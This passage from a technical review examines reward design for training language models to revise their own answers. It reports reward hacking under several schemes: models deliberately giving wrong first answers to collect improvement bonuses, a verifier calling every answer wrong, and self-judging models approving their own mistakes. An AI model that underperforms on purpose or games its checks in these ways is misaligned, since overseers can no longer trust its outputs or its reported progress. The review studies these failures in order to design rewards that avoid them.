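Qu and colleagues correctly describe these gains as two to three times as large as those from ordinary training, but the absolute differences are 0.9 and 1.1 points. For DeepScaleR, the largest difference was on AIME 2024, a contest with 30 problems, where accuracy was 47.2% with the bonus and 44.5% with ordinary training. On the 500 MATH problems, accuracy was 85.1% with the bonus and 84.9% with ordinary training.

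The savings in length are larger. Models trained with MRT needed 1.2 to 1.6 times fewer tokens to reach the same accuracy as models trained on the final answer alone. A direct penalty on length also shortened the output, but it lowered DeepScaleR's average accuracy to 50.8%. These results fit the idea that MRT rewards a model for reaching a point where it could already answer correctly.

One version of MRT more closely resembles SCoRe's two-attempt setup. The model writes a solution, looks for a faulty step, goes back to it and continues from there. The Llama models in this experiment could not produce useful examples of going back, so Qu and colleagues first had to teach the behavior with supervised examples. After this supervised training, a 3B model trained with MRT used 1.6 times fewer tokens than one trained with ordinary GRPO.

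MRT also needs more computation during training, because estimating progress requires extra answers from the middle of each trace. Qu and colleagues believe MRT would still perform better if both methods had the same total computation for training and use, but they did not run that comparison.

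## When rewards for improvement produce worse first attempts

SCoRe credits the first attempt with r1 alone, but many other methods use full-trajectory credit, which trains every attempt in an episode on the same total reward. This credits an early attempt for what it makes possible later, but when combined with a progress bonus, it can also give a wrong first answer more credit than a right one.

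### What the first attempt earns under shared credit

Suppose training credits the first attempt with its own reward plus the second attempt's reward, including the bonus, discounted by d. The first attempt's return, meaning the total credit it receives, is then

r1 + d[r2 + α(r2 − r1)] = (1 − dα)r1 + d(1 + α)r2

Once dα exceeds 1, the weight on r1 is negative. With SCoRe's α = 10 and no discount (d = 1), the return is −9r1 + 11r2.

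| First attempt | Second attempt | First attempt's credit in SCoRe | First attempt's return with shared credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 0 | 11 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −9 |

A model that can answer correctly on the first attempt would get the highest return by answering incorrectly first and correctly second. This raises the return by dα − 1, which is 9 here, compared with answering correctly both times.

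Ordinary mistakes earn less reward than deliberate ones, because the model usually fails to correct them. On MATH, the finished SCoRe model changed 2.3% of its right first answers to wrong ones and corrected 14.5% of its wrong ones. At those rates, a right first answer would earn a slightly higher return on average than a wrong one (1.74 versus 1.60). At the untrained Gemini's rates (30% of right answers changed to wrong, about 10% of wrong answers corrected), a right first answer would earn much less than a wrong one (−1.30 versus 1.07). Shared credit would therefore have discouraged right first answers from the start of training, before the model had learned to make mistakes on purpose.

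Kumar and colleagues report no run with shared credit and α = 10. In their run with d = 0.8 and α = 1, dα was 0.8, just below the threshold, and the model stopped changing its answers instead of making its first attempts worse.

### Why the guarantee for potential-based shaping does not apply

Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that one kind of added reward never changes which policies are best. It uses a potential Φ, a function that assigns a number to every state, where a state is the situation in which the model makes its next decision. For each step from a state s to the next state s′, the learner receives an extra

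dΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With two attempts there are three states: the problem alone (s0), the problem with a first attempt (s1), and the end of the episode (s2). Over the whole episode, the extra rewards add up to

[dΦ(s1) − Φ(s0)] + d[dΦ(s2) − Φ(s1)] = d²Φ(s2) − Φ(s0)

The middle state's potential cancels. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s0) remains. This term depends on the problem but not on what the model writes, so it cannot make one policy better than another.

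SCoRe's bonus resembles the second step of such a scheme, with potentials of αr1 after the first attempt and αr2 after the second. It differs in two ways. The final potential is αr2 instead of zero, and the first attempt never receives its own share, dαr1, for reaching a right answer. A version that met the conditions would add dαr1 to the first attempt's reward and subtract αr1 from the second's. The total return would then be

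r1 + dαr1 + d(r2 − αr1) = r1 + dr2

This is the same as having no bonus. The guarantee would remove the reward for failing first, but also any extra reward for correcting a mistake.

The guarantee also requires the potential to be fixed and to depend only on the current state, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distilled Reward Shaping*. Their method gives individual tokens extra rewards that sum to zero within each step, so the rewards can be written as differences of a potential that is zero at both ends of the step. They still claim no guarantee, because this potential is not fixed. SCoRe's bonus does meet the condition, since the answer checker never changes. It falls outside the guarantee only because of how it treats the beginning and end of the episode.

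A bonus can reward progress without rewarding a bad start if it measures progress from the question instead of from the first attempt. Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026) do this in *Self-Induced Outcome Potential* for agents that search for information over several turns. They sample several episodes per question and group the final answers by meaning. Each turn earns credit for how much it raises the probability of the answers in the group containing its own episode's final answer, with more credit if that group appears reliable. Over an episode, the credits add up to the net change in potential from the question to the end, so a turn that sets the agent back loses as much credit as a later turn can gain by undoing the setback.

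In the two-attempt setting with d = 1, this would add αr1 to the first attempt's reward and α(r2 − r1) to the second's, giving a total return of r1 + (1 + α)r2. The bonus still changes what training favors because its final potential is not zero, but the weight on r1 stays positive.

### How CoCoS weights the first attempt

CoCoS, the method for small programming models from *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, uses full-trajectory credit and restores part of the first attempt's reward:

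(r2 − r1) + w·r1 = r2 − (1 − w)r1

Here r1 and r2 are the shares of tests that the first and second programs pass. The model samples several episodes for each problem. Each episode's total reward, minus the average total of the other episodes, sets the size and direction of the update for both attempts. As with SCoRe's bonus, subtracting part of r1 doesn't change the second attempt's update on average, so w mainly affects the first attempt.

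The CoCoS researchers compared four values of w. With w = 0, training often increased the difference between the rewards by making the first attempt worse. With w = 1, only the second attempt's reward counts, and the two answers became so closely coupled that the model did not learn to correct itself. With w = 2, both rewards count equally, and training became unstable, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of telling which attempt had earned the total. They chose w = 0.5.

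The table shows results for Qwen2.5-1.5B on MBPP. Self-Corrector trains a separate model to make the corrections, and Turn-RL, described earlier, trains only second attempts.

| Method | First attempt | Second attempt | Fixes | Breaks | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.0% | 10.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | +1.2 |
| Self-Corrector | 43.8% | 48.8% | 11.2% | 6.2% | +5.0 |
| Turn-RL | 46.4% | 48.6% | 4.0% | 1.8% | +2.2 |
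| CoCoS, w = 0.5 | 45.0% | 54.2% | 11.0% | 1.8% | +9.2 |

CoCoS made about as many fixes as Self-Corrector with less than a third of the breaks. Its large rise in first-attempt accuracy is less impressive given that the starting model answered without examples, while the original Qwen had scored 43.8% with three worked examples in its prompt. Turn-RL's 46.4% is a better comparison, and it suggests that w = 0.5 lowered first-attempt accuracy only a little. None of the methods compared uses reinforcement learning on first attempts alone, which would show the reduction more clearly.

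The same results show why w matters so much. The finished model kept 96% of its correct first answers correct (43.2 of 45.0 points) and fixed 20% of its wrong ones (11.0 of 55.0). The average return for each kind of first answer follows from these rates. The last column assumes that the model always corrects a deliberate error.

| Weight w | Right first answer | Ordinary wrong answer | Deliberate error |
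|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.04 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 1 |

With w = 0, even an ordinary mistake yields more reward on average than a right answer, so the reward favors worse first attempts. At these rates, ordinary mistakes lose that advantage once w exceeds 0.24. With w = 0.5, a wrong first answer yields more reward than a right one only if the model corrects it more than 46% of the time, which it could do only with mistakes that are easy to reverse. The calculation treats programs as either right or wrong, but training gave partial credit, so the exact thresholds would differ.

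In one of the paper's examples of a successful correction, the model turns a failing program into a correct one only by renaming a function. The tests call test_duplicate, but the first program, whose logic is right, names the function contains_duplicate, so every test fails. This episode would return 1, while two correct programs would return 0.5. The CoCoS researchers present the mistake as an ordinary naming error, and a single example can't show that training encouraged it. A count of such trivial repairs among the 11.0% of fixes would help to show whether it did.

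Part of the gain came from partial credit. With rewards of only 0 or 1, the first attempt was again right on 45.0% of problems, but the second reached 51.2% instead of 54.2%. The gain also varied between models. Between the first and second attempts, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 59.4% for Llama 3.2 1B and from 48.2% to 60.4% for DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B. Turn-RL gave DeepSeek-Coder a larger net gain, 19.0 points compared with 12.2, but both attempts were less accurate.

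### Deliberate errors with a milder reward

The clearest case of a model learning to make mistakes comes from Ding and colleagues. Their vision-language model writes both answers in one response, so a single reward trains both. They tested a shaped reward from an earlier method, SRPO, which gives 1 for a correction, 0.75 for two right answers, 0 for two wrong answers and −0.25 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. This equals r2 − 0.25r1, where r1 and r2 score the first and second answers, each 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

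After about 200 training steps, the model began to exploit this reward. It reasoned correctly, gave a wrong first answer anyway, and then made a trivial correction. Training became unstable, and the model's reasoning got worse overall.

This reward penalizes a correct first answer only half as much as CoCoS does with w = 0.5. The table shows each return divided by its weight on r2, which puts the runs on the same scale.

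| Training run | First attempt's return | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| CoCoS, w = 0 | r2 − r1 | Weakened first attempts |
| CoCoS, w = 0.5 | r2 − 0.5r1 | Net gain of 9.2 points |
| Vision-language model, shaped reward | r2 − 0.25r1 | Deliberate errors |
| CoCoS, w = 1 | r2 | No learning of self-correction |
| SCoRe variant, α = 1, d = 0.8 | r2 + 0.125r1 | Behavior collapse |
| CoCoS, w = 2 | r2 + r1 | Unstable training |

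With shared credit and no discount, SCoRe's bonus would be r2 − 0.82r1 on this scale, which is closer to the CoCoS run that failed than to the one that worked.

The weight on r1 does not decide the outcome alone. A deliberate error that is always corrected gains 0.25 with the shaped reward and 0.5 in CoCoS, yet only the model with the smaller incentive is known to have learned to make such errors. One likely reason is that the models differ in ability. To gain from a deliberate error, a model must already be able to find the right answer, and training can reinforce the behavior only after the model has produced it by chance. An 8-billion-parameter model that writes both answers in one response can reuse its correct reasoning in the second, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model that repairs one mistake in five produces fewer corrected errors for training to reinforce. If ability is the reason,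 a value of w that is safe for a small model may not be safe for a stronger one.

Ding and colleagues' remedy suggests that the problem came more from how credit was assigned than from the reward itself. The first stage of their method excludes the first answer from the update but keeps almost the same reward, weighted at 90%, with the other 10% for the answer's format. The reward stayed stable in this stage. However, the stage also used a KL penalty and recombined responses, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the change in credit.

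The second stage trains the first answer only when both answers are right or both are wrong. In those cases, a right first answer earns 0.75 and a wrong one earns 0, which removes the incentive to get the first answer wrong. Training with the second stage alone lowered the average score on seven benchmarks from 71.7% to 69.8%.

### What a small bonus did to chart programs

*MM-ReCoder* has the most complete comparison of training strategies. Its model writes a program to draw a chart, receives either the resulting image or an error message, and then revises the program. Because of this feedback, the task is not intrinsic self-correction, and an intentional mistake is easier to repair.

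With full-trajectory credit, the reward for an episode is

r2 + w·r1 + η (the last term only if r2 > r1)

Here w adds to the first attempt's reward and subtracts nothing, so w = 0 corresponds to w = 1 in CoCoS. Each reward is a score between 0 and 1 that mostly measures how closely the chart's type, layout, text and colors match the original, with a small part for format. The bonus η is the same for any improvement, however small.

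The table gives results on the ChartMimic benchmark. The score is out of 100, and a repeat means the second program is the same as the first.

| Training | Programs that run | Score | Improved | Degraded | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trajectory, no bonus | 91.8% → 95.2% | 81.8 → 83.9 | 3.4% | 2.6% | 46.9% |
| Full trajectory, η = 0.1 | 64.5% → 96.0% | 66.7 → 84.3 | 87.5% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
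| Full trajectory, η = 0.1, w = 0.5 | 96.5% → 97.5% | 85.0 → 85.5 | 2.2% | 2.2% | 55.6% |
| Turn-wise | 94.5% → 96.8% | 82.7 → 83.4 | 2.7% | 1.6% | 63.0% |
| Shared first attempt | 91.7% → 95.8% | 79.8 → 82.6 | 14.4% | 8.4% | 16.8% |
| Shared first attempt, then full trajectory | 94.3% → 97.7% | 83.7 → 86.0 | 12.1% | 8.2% | 21.6% |
| The same, with η = 0.1, w = 0.5 in the second stage | 96.5% → 96.3% | 83.7 → 83.5 | 1.8% | 2.7% | 81.1% |

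A bonus of 0.1 was enough to ruin the first attempt. More than a third of first programs no longer ran, and 87.5% of charts then "improved". On charts that rendered both times, the average improvement was 10.11 points, compared with 0.21 without the bonus. The final charts were hardly better, at 84.3 instead of 83.9, so almost all of the apparent progress came from the weaker start. (The first attempt's score of 66.7 is higher than its execution rate of 64.5%, which is odd if a program that fails to run scores zero. One of the two figures may be wrong, but both show a steep fall.)

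Two features of the training help explain why such a small bonus had such a large effect. With w = 0, a bad first program carries no penalty, and a first program that crashes almost guarantees that the second will score higher. GRPO's normalization also makes the size of the bonus irrelevant when a group has only two reward values. If all eight final charts in a group score 0.84 and four episodes receive the bonus, those four get a weight of about +1 and the others about −1, whether the bonus is 0.1 or 10.

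Adding half of the first attempt's score to the reward (w = 0.5) restored the first programs, but the model then repeated itself in 55.6% of cases. With this weight, lowering the first score by more than 0.2 loses more reward than the 0.1 bonus for improvement adds. A smaller flaw would still have increased the total reward, because lowering the first score by 0.02 loses only 0.01 and gains the 0.1 bonus. The model apparently did not learn this, since only 2.2% of charts improved.

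*MM-ReCoder* attributes the repetition to the model's initially poor revisions. After supervised training, revising a program that already ran lowered its score by 0.54 points on average, so keeping the program unchanged was the better choice. Revising also lowered Gemini's score on MATH at first.

Repetition did little harm to chart quality. The model trained with η = 0.1 and w = 0.5 had the best first attempts in the table, and its final score of 85.5 was only half a point below the best.

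### Several revisions of one first attempt

To address this problem, *MM-ReCoder* first trains the model only on its revisions. For each chart, the current model writes one first program and eight different revisions of it, and training compares these revisions only with each other. All eight episodes have the same r1, so a worse first program can't give one episode an advantage over another.

After this stage, 14.4% of charts improved and 8.4% got worse, with an average improvement of 0.72 points on charts that rendered both times. Only 16.8% of programs were repeats. However, the first score of 79.8 and the final score of 82.6 were both lower than in the full-trajectory run without a bonus.

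The second stage trains both attempts together on the final score alone. The first score rose to 83.7 and the final score to 86.0, while repeats increased only to 21.6%, compared with 46.9% when the same joint training began from the original starting point. Joint training suppressed revision less once revising improved the score on average. Each stage is one pass through the data, so the two-stage model may have had twice as much reinforcement learning as the others, which could explain part of its higher score.

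Two variations did worse. The turn-wise strategy used shared first attempts for only half of the samples and trained single programs on the other half. Most of its revisions were repeats. Adding the bonus and the weight on r1 to the second stage raised repeats to 81.1%, and then revising slightly lowered the score.

The two-stage method may still make the first attempt slightly worse. The final version of the model, which also learned from another model's ratings of its charts, scored 83.5 on its first program and 84.8 on its second. A model trained the same way on single programs scored 84.3, and 95.0% of its programs ran, compared with 92.5% for the two-stage model. Nothing suggests, however, that the two-stage model learned to make mistakes that it could then fix.

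In a related arrangement, *Understanding the Behaviors of Environment-aware Information Retrieval* (2026) trains both turns at once. The model writes a search query, looks at the results and writes a better query. The method samples four first queries and four second queries for each of them, instead of 16 separate episodes. Averaging the reward over a first query's four branches gives a steadier estimate of how useful that query was. The method compares each second query only with the others that follow the same first query. Later queries count for more in the total reward, but nothing is subtracted for a good first query, so a bad one brings no extra reward.

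### Rewards anchored on the first attempt

Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MusaCoder*, give most of the weight to the first attempt. Their models write GPU kernels, the low-level programs that carry out calculations on graphics processors. A program compiles and tests each kernel, and if it fails, the model sees the errors and tries again, up to three attempts in all. With s1 as the first attempt's score and smax as the best score in the episode, the reward is

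w·s1 + (1 − w)·smax + early-success bonus

They set w to 0.75. The last term gives a larger bonus for success on the first attempt than on the second, and no bonus for success on later attempts. A kernel scores −1 if it fails to compile or fails every test, and between −0.5 and 0 if it is partly correct. A correct kernel scores at least 1, and faster correct kernels score more.

Without bonuses for speed and early success, a correct first kernel earns a reward of 1. A complete failure followed by a correct kernel earns 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 1 = −0.5, and three complete failures earn −1. Failing first therefore always earns less than succeeding first, even if the model is certain to succeed later.

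Training updates only the first attempt, but including the later attempts in its reward helps on hard problems. If all eight first kernels for a problem score −1, GRPO cannot learn from the first attempts alone because their rewards are identical. With the later attempts included, a first kernel that the model managed to repair gets at least −0.5, while one it could not repair stays at −1. Training can then favor first drafts that are closer to working.

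Cheng and colleagues argue that rewarding only the final or best attempt would encourage weaker first attempts. Their formula supports a milder version of this claim. With w = 0 and no early-success bonus, a correct first kernel and a correct later one would receive the same reward. Failing first would not increase the reward, and it would not reduce it if the repair were certain.

Without this reward scheme, the share of correct kernels fell from 88.6% to 83.5%, and the share of problems with at least one correct kernel in eight samples fell from 93.2% to 88.4%. Before reinforcement learning, 79.4% of the model's kernels were correct. The model therefore still improved without the scheme, but by less, so the ablation does not show first attempts getting worse during training.

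The drawback of this protection is that training never directly rewards a good revision. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and train repair separately. When every kernel for a problem fails, they put one failed kernel and its error message into a new prompt and later train the model to repair it. Because the failed kernel is now part of the prompt, it can't earn any credit. They use such prompts sparingly and mainly late in training, because too many could make first attempts worse.

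*Progress-SQL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a reward for improvement and offsets it with a reward for early success. The model turns a question into a database query and revises it until the query returns the right result or the model runs out of turns. The improvement reward is proportional to the increase in similarity to the correct query between the first and last attempts. If similarity doesn't increase, the model receives a fixed penalty.

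On its own, this reward would favor poor first attempts, because a correct first query ends the episode with no improvement and so incurs the penalty. Wrong queries also bring helpful feedback during training, because the system compares them with the correct query and names the faulty parts, such as a missing join between two tables.

The reward for success makes up for this by shrinking with every turn. Let c be the reward for success on the first attempt, dc the reward on the second, u the weight on progress and m the size of the penalty. Immediate success earns c − m, and success on the second attempt earns dc + uΔ, if the other rewards are equal. Immediate success is better when

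(1 − d)c > uΔ + m

Zhang, Wang and colleagues chose their weights so that later success generally has a lower maximum reward. Increasing the progress reward without also increasing c or decreasing d could reverse that order.

### Weak first attempts without a bonus for improvement

Even without a progress bonus, full-trajectory credit can reward a bad first attempt. *MTDrive* (2026), which trains a model to plan a car's path over several turns, gives the example of a poor first plan followed by a good second one. If the total is positive, the update makes both plans more probable, and the first plan's low score weakens the credit for the second. *MTDrive* instead scores each turn separately and compares it only with the same turn in other episodes.

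This problem is weaker than the one the progress bonus creates. If the total reward is r1 + r2, a better first plan still raises it unless it makes the second plan worse. Poor first plans get undeserved credit in some episodes, but training does not favor them on average. *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning* fits this analysis. It gives a reward of 1 for success on any attempt and no bonus for improvement, so failing first has no advantage. When tested on a single attempt, the resulting model did slightly better than one trained only on single attempts.

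Training can favor bad first answers even without a bonus, if they make a later task easier. The model trained by Jiang and colleagues judges its own answer before deciding whether to revise it. Normally they reward both the answer and the judgment for being correct. In one ablation they removed the reward for the first answer and instead credited that answer with the full reward for the judgment. The model could then earn that reward by giving any wrong answer and calling it wrong. It ended up almost always writing "The answer is wrong".

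## Revising only after a detected error, and other changes to the episode

In SCoRe, the model attempts every problem twice, including the many it solves the first time. Several later methods change the episode. In some, the model tries again only after a check or an outside signal has marked its answer as wrong. Others add corrections to the training data by recombining the model's own responses, or move the revision into the reasoning before the answer.

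### PAG: answer, check, and revise only if the check fails

In Jiang and colleagues' method, PAG ("policy as generative verifier"), one model both answers and checks. The model writes a solution, and the training program then prompts it to check that solution step by step, explain any mistake, and end with either "The answer is correct" or "The answer is wrong". If the verdict is "correct", the episode ends. If it is "wrong", the model writes a second attempt with its first solution and its criticism in its context.

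During training, an answer checker scores every part of the episode. Each attempt earns 1 if it is correct, and the model's self-check earns 1 if its verdict is correct. Credit is turn-level, so no part is rewarded for the success of a later one. After training, the model relies on its own verdicts.

Training greatly improved those verdicts. On MATH, Qwen2.5-1.5B identified 4.4% of its wrong answers as wrong before PAG and 65.8% after. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share rose from 14.3% to 76.4%. After training, the 1.5B model confirmed 91.2% of its right answers and the 7B model confirmed 94.2%.

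The improvement in final accuracy was much smaller. The table compares PAG with ordinary training on two attempts. The last row shows the average across four mathematics tests.

| Model and test | Ordinary training, first → final answer | PAG, first → final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | 62.1% → 64.0% | 62.2% → 65.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 33.3% → 35.4% | 35.1% → 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, four tests | 35.8% → 36.9% | 36.3% → 38.3% |

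PAG's final answers are 1.2 to 1.4 points more accurate than those of ordinary training. But for Llama, PAG's net gain is smaller (1.6 points compared with 2.1), so its advantage there comes from better first attempts. PAG also writes up to three texts per problem, two attempts and a check. When Jiang and colleagues gave ordinary training three attempts, the 1.5B model reached 64.5%, reducing PAG's lead from 1.2 points to 0.7.

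The verdicts help explain why the gain is so modest. The 1.5B model had become able to find mistakes more easily than it could correct them. At its rates, the check flags about 30% of all problems: 24.9% where the answer is wrong and 5.5% where it is right. The net gain of 3.0 points means that fixes exceed breaks by that amount. The model therefore repaired between 12% of the flagged wrong answers, if it broke none of the flagged right ones, and 34%, if it broke all of them. Even when the check correctly reported an error, the second attempt failed at least about two times in three.

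One published example shows how closely checking and solving can overlap. The model must find the remainder when 129³⁴ + 96³⁸ is divided by 11. In its first attempt, it gives the remainder of 64 as 10 instead of 9 and ends with 6. During the check, the model recalculates the powers and gets the correct answer, 9, without pointing to the mistaken step. The check therefore contains the new solution before the second attempt begins.

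Jiang and colleagues also trained the check alone, with no reward for answers and no revision. When they ran this model through PAG's full episode, its first and final answers had both improved, but less than with full PAG. On a separate test of finding errors in mathematical solutions, the model scored 78.1, compared with 78.5 for full PAG and 23.9 for the untrained model. Training the check on stored answers instead of fresh ones gave 72.0. The model therefore learns to detect errors mainly by judging its own current answers, and practice in revising adds little.

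### What happens when the check receives credit for later answers

Turn-level credit was essential. When Jiang and colleagues let later rewards count towards earlier parts of the episode, the model ended up calling every answer wrong. They explain that calling a correct answer wrong can then earn a reward, because it opens another turn.

We can judge the strength of this incentive from the rewards. Suppose later rewards count in full and the model repeats its right answers when revising.

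| First answer | Verdict | Reward for the verdict | Reward for the second attempt | Total credit for the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | "Correct" | 1 | No second attempt | 1 |
| Right | "Wrong" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | "Correct" | 0 | No second attempt | 0 |
| Wrong | "Wrong" | 1 | 0, or more if repaired | 1 or more |

Saying "wrong" never earns less than saying "correct", and it requires no judgment. A false alarm loses the 1 point for the check, but repeating the right answer earns it back. Even if the model spoiled 10% of its right answers on revision and never repaired a wrong one, saying "correct" would earn more only when the model was more than 91% sure its first answer was right. With turn-level credit, the column for the second attempt no longer counts, and only a true verdict earns anything.

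Rewarding only the last output of the episode had the opposite effect. The model learned to judge every answer correct, so it never revised, and final accuracy equaled first-attempt accuracy. Under this scheme, the model earns a reward of 1 for a verdict of "correct" whenever its first answer is right, and a model that rarely fixes its mistakes loses little reward by never looking for them. This is another form of behavior collapse, in which the model keeps its first answer by approving it instead of copying it.

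As described earlier, removing the first attempt's own reward made the model write poor first answers that were easy to judge. Final accuracy nevertheless rose normally in that run, so a developer who watched only final accuracy would have missed the problem. (The paper's text states that the share of wrong answers identified as wrong fell to zero, which cannot be right for a model that almost always says "wrong".)

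PAG avoids another problem by checking the model's verdicts against known answers. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) examines training in which the model's own verdicts supply the reward. The model can then increase its reward either by answering better or by judging more leniently, and the training objective does not distinguish between the two. The model also has the same biases when it judges as when it answers, so it tends to accept its own mistakes. Without countermeasures, it can come to approve almost everything.

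*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tests revision guided by a model's own feedback and trains on cases in which that feedback turned a wrong solution into a right one. Without known answers, a 12B model came fairly close to the results it achieved with them. A 1B model did worse with this method than with a simpler one in which the verifier only labels solutions. PAG needs known answers for training, which Jiang and colleagues list as its main limitation. These results suggest that small models in particular would struggle without them.

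Larger developers have used self-checking more sparingly. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a phase of reinforcement learning in which the model judges its own attempts, mostly on difficult problems. This phase starts only when the model's answers stop improving. Judging is easier than solving and usually earns more reward, so the developers tie the influence of judging on training to the quality of the solutions. This keeps the model from benefiting from easy judgments alone. They report faster training and better answers.

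### Does selective revision remove behavior collapse?

Jiang and colleagues measure collapse by the answer change ratio, which fell quickly in ordinary two-attempt training and stayed much higher with PAG. The two ratios measure slightly different things. Ordinary training produces a second attempt on every problem, so its ratio includes all the correct answers that the model should keep. PAG produces a second attempt only on flagged problems, so its ratio covers only those.

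Suppose two models change their answers on the same 20% of problems. If one revises every answer, its ratio of changed answers to revision attempts is 20%. If the other revises only the 30% of problems that its check flags, its ratio is 67%. A model that always revises and is right 62% of the time at first would have a ratio of no more than 38% even if it revised perfectly. Part of PAG's advantage on this measure therefore comes from how the ratio is defined.

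However, selective revision weakens the incentive that causes collapse. When the 1.5B model must revise every answer, copying the first attempt earns a reward on about 62% of problems. Only about 18% of flagged answers are correct, so copying them earns a reward much less often. The model can therefore gain much more by changing its answer, provided that its check is accurate. If the check flagged answers at random, copying would earn a reward as often as before.

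The ablations support this explanation. When the model still wrote a check but revised regardless of the verdict, the answer change ratio collapsed again and final accuracy fell below PAG's. This version also trained the check, so training the model to judge answers was not enough to prevent collapse without also using the verdict to decide which answers to revise.

A better test of whether the model has learned to revise is to remove the check after training. Jiang and colleagues did this by having the PAG-trained model make up to eight attempts in a row, revising its answer every time. With more attempts, its accuracy approached that of the same model with the check. This suggests that training had improved the revisions, and that the higher ratio did not come only from selecting which answers to revise. However, the gap was larger with few attempts, which is how most people would use the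 model. Jiang and colleagues also report accuracy for this experiment without separating wrong answers that were fixed from right answers that were broken.

More attempts with the check also helped, but most of the gain came between the first and second attempts. Training with four attempts instead of two raised accuracy at the eighth attempt by 1.0 point.

### "Try again" after a wrong answer

Liu and colleagues have the training program, rather than the model, detect errors. The program ends the episode if the model's answer is right. If the answer is wrong, the program adds "Try again" and the model answers again with all its earlier attempts in view, usually up to five times. They call the method Unary Feedback as Observation (UFO) because the model receives only one kind of feedback.

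This is not intrinsic self-correction, because the message reveals that the model's answer was wrong. Even a blank message would reveal this, since a right answer would have ended the episode. To use the trained model in the same way, a person or program must be able to recognize a wrong answer.

The reward favors early success and new answers. If the model succeeds on attempt L, it earns d^L, and if it never succeeds it earns 0. The program then subtracts a penalty for repetition,

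λ(1 − E/T)

where T is the number of attempts made, E is the number of different answers among them, and λ sets the penalty's strength. With d = 0.5, success on the first attempt earns 0.5, success on the second 0.25, and success on the fifth about 0.03. Five identical wrong answers lose 0.8λ, while five different ones lose nothing. Failing on purpose never pays, because every extra attempt at least halves the reward.

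Liu and colleagues compared this halving with a reward that falls in equal steps and with one that stays constant. Success rates were similar, but halving reduced the number of attempts by roughly 10%. During training with the repetition penalty, the share of answers that were new rose from 80% to more than 90%.

The often-quoted improvement of up to 14% comes from a comparison with a model trained on single attempts, which wrote five independent answers per problem and succeeded if any was right. At their best, models trained on five or ten attempts did just over 6% better in relative terms than one trained on single attempts. Across five small Qwen and Llama models, the share of mathematics problems solved within five attempts rose by 5.5 to 10.9 percentage points. For Qwen2.5-3B, it rose from 79.7% to 88.5%.

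Scores on most of the other tests also improved, but on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles, Llama 3.2 3B's score fell from 44.5% to 39.8%.

The gains on multiple-choice tests are harder to interpret. MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, offers four options per question, so a model that never repeated a rejected answer would find the right one by its fourth attempt, even by guessing. Qwen2.5-3B rose from 66.8% to 85.2% there, and the increase could come entirely from repeating itself less. On GPQA, which also has four options, it still reached only 52.3% in five attempts. Either it kept repeating options it had already tried, or it often failed to answer in the required format.

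Models that received an explicit request to try again, in both training and testing, did more than 8% better at their peak than models that received a blank message. The wording of the request made little difference. Models that saw the request only in training also improved, so some of what they learned did not depend on reading it during testing.

More informative feedback does not guarantee real revision either. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trains a model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose tools can prove that a program meets its specification. The model has up to four attempts and sees the verifier's output after each failure. In the training logs, it made only minimal edits after 52.5% of failures. Training mainly improved its first attempts and did not produce reliable repair. Revising only after a known failure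 removes the risk of breaking a right answer, but the model can still settle on superficial changes if it does not know how to fix the problem.

Liu and colleagues' decay and penalty are rules of thumb. *Learning to Correct* (2026) also trains models on repeated attempts with right-or-wrong feedback, but it derives the weight of each attempt from its training objective, which measures success over several attempts.

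### Building corrections from separate responses

Ding and colleagues keep the revision inside a single response and change the episodes available for training. As described earlier, their method, Octopus, makes up for the shortage of wrong-to-right responses by recombining the parts of responses before and after a special marker.

For example, if three of the eight original responses end correctly, the program adds five successful combinations and three unsuccessful ones, making eight of each. When it runs out of combinations that go from a wrong answer to a right one, it uses combinations in which both answers are right. Some of the unsuccessful combinations go from a right answer to a wrong one, so training also discourages that change.

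The combinations make sense only because each ending is a complete solution. The prompt tells the model to start again "from scratch" after the marker, so the new solution does not refer to details of the old one. When Ding and colleagues also tried using beginnings as endings and endings as beginnings, training collapsed because the two kinds of text differ too much.

In these combinations, as in Pair-SFT, the model wrote the right answer without seeing the wrong one it is now paired with. Training on such a pair rewards a fresh, correct solution after a mistake, whether or not the model has found the mistake. Octopus improves on Pair-SFT by using current responses and penalizing bad endings. But it cannot create a correction when all eight endings for a problem are wrong, which is when the model most needs one.

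The table compares Octopus with other methods that start from the same 8-billion-parameter model, which averaged 62.2% on seven tests before training. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that adjusts the probability of whole responses instead of single tokens. SRPO encourages reflection through prompts and the shaped reward described in the discussion of deliberate errors.

| Method | Responses generated per problem | Average accuracy | Seconds per training step |
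|---|---|---|---|
| GSPO | 8 | 66.6% | 753 |
| GSPO | 16 | 70.7% | 1,323 |
| SRPO | 16 | 68.3% | 1,543 |
| Octopus | 8, extended to 16 | 71.7% | 958 |

Octopus gained 9.5 points over the original model, and ordinary reinforcement learning with 16 responses accounts for 8.5 of them. Recombining responses added the other point and reduced the time per step by 28%. With eight generated responses each, Octopus beat GSPO by 5.1 points, but Octopus also first had supervised training with corrections from a larger model.

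Ding and colleagues report that answers after the marker are more accurate than those before it, and that accuracy on one of the tests kept rising when they inserted more markers to force further revisions. They do not report how often the trained model corrects wrong answers or spoils right ones, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from more corrections and how much from fewer spoiled answers.

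### S²R: more attempts for harder problems

*S²R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same rule as PAG but teaches it with supervised examples before reinforcement learning begins. Within one long response, the model solves the problem and checks its solution. It stops if it judges the solution correct and solves the problem again if it judges it incorrect.

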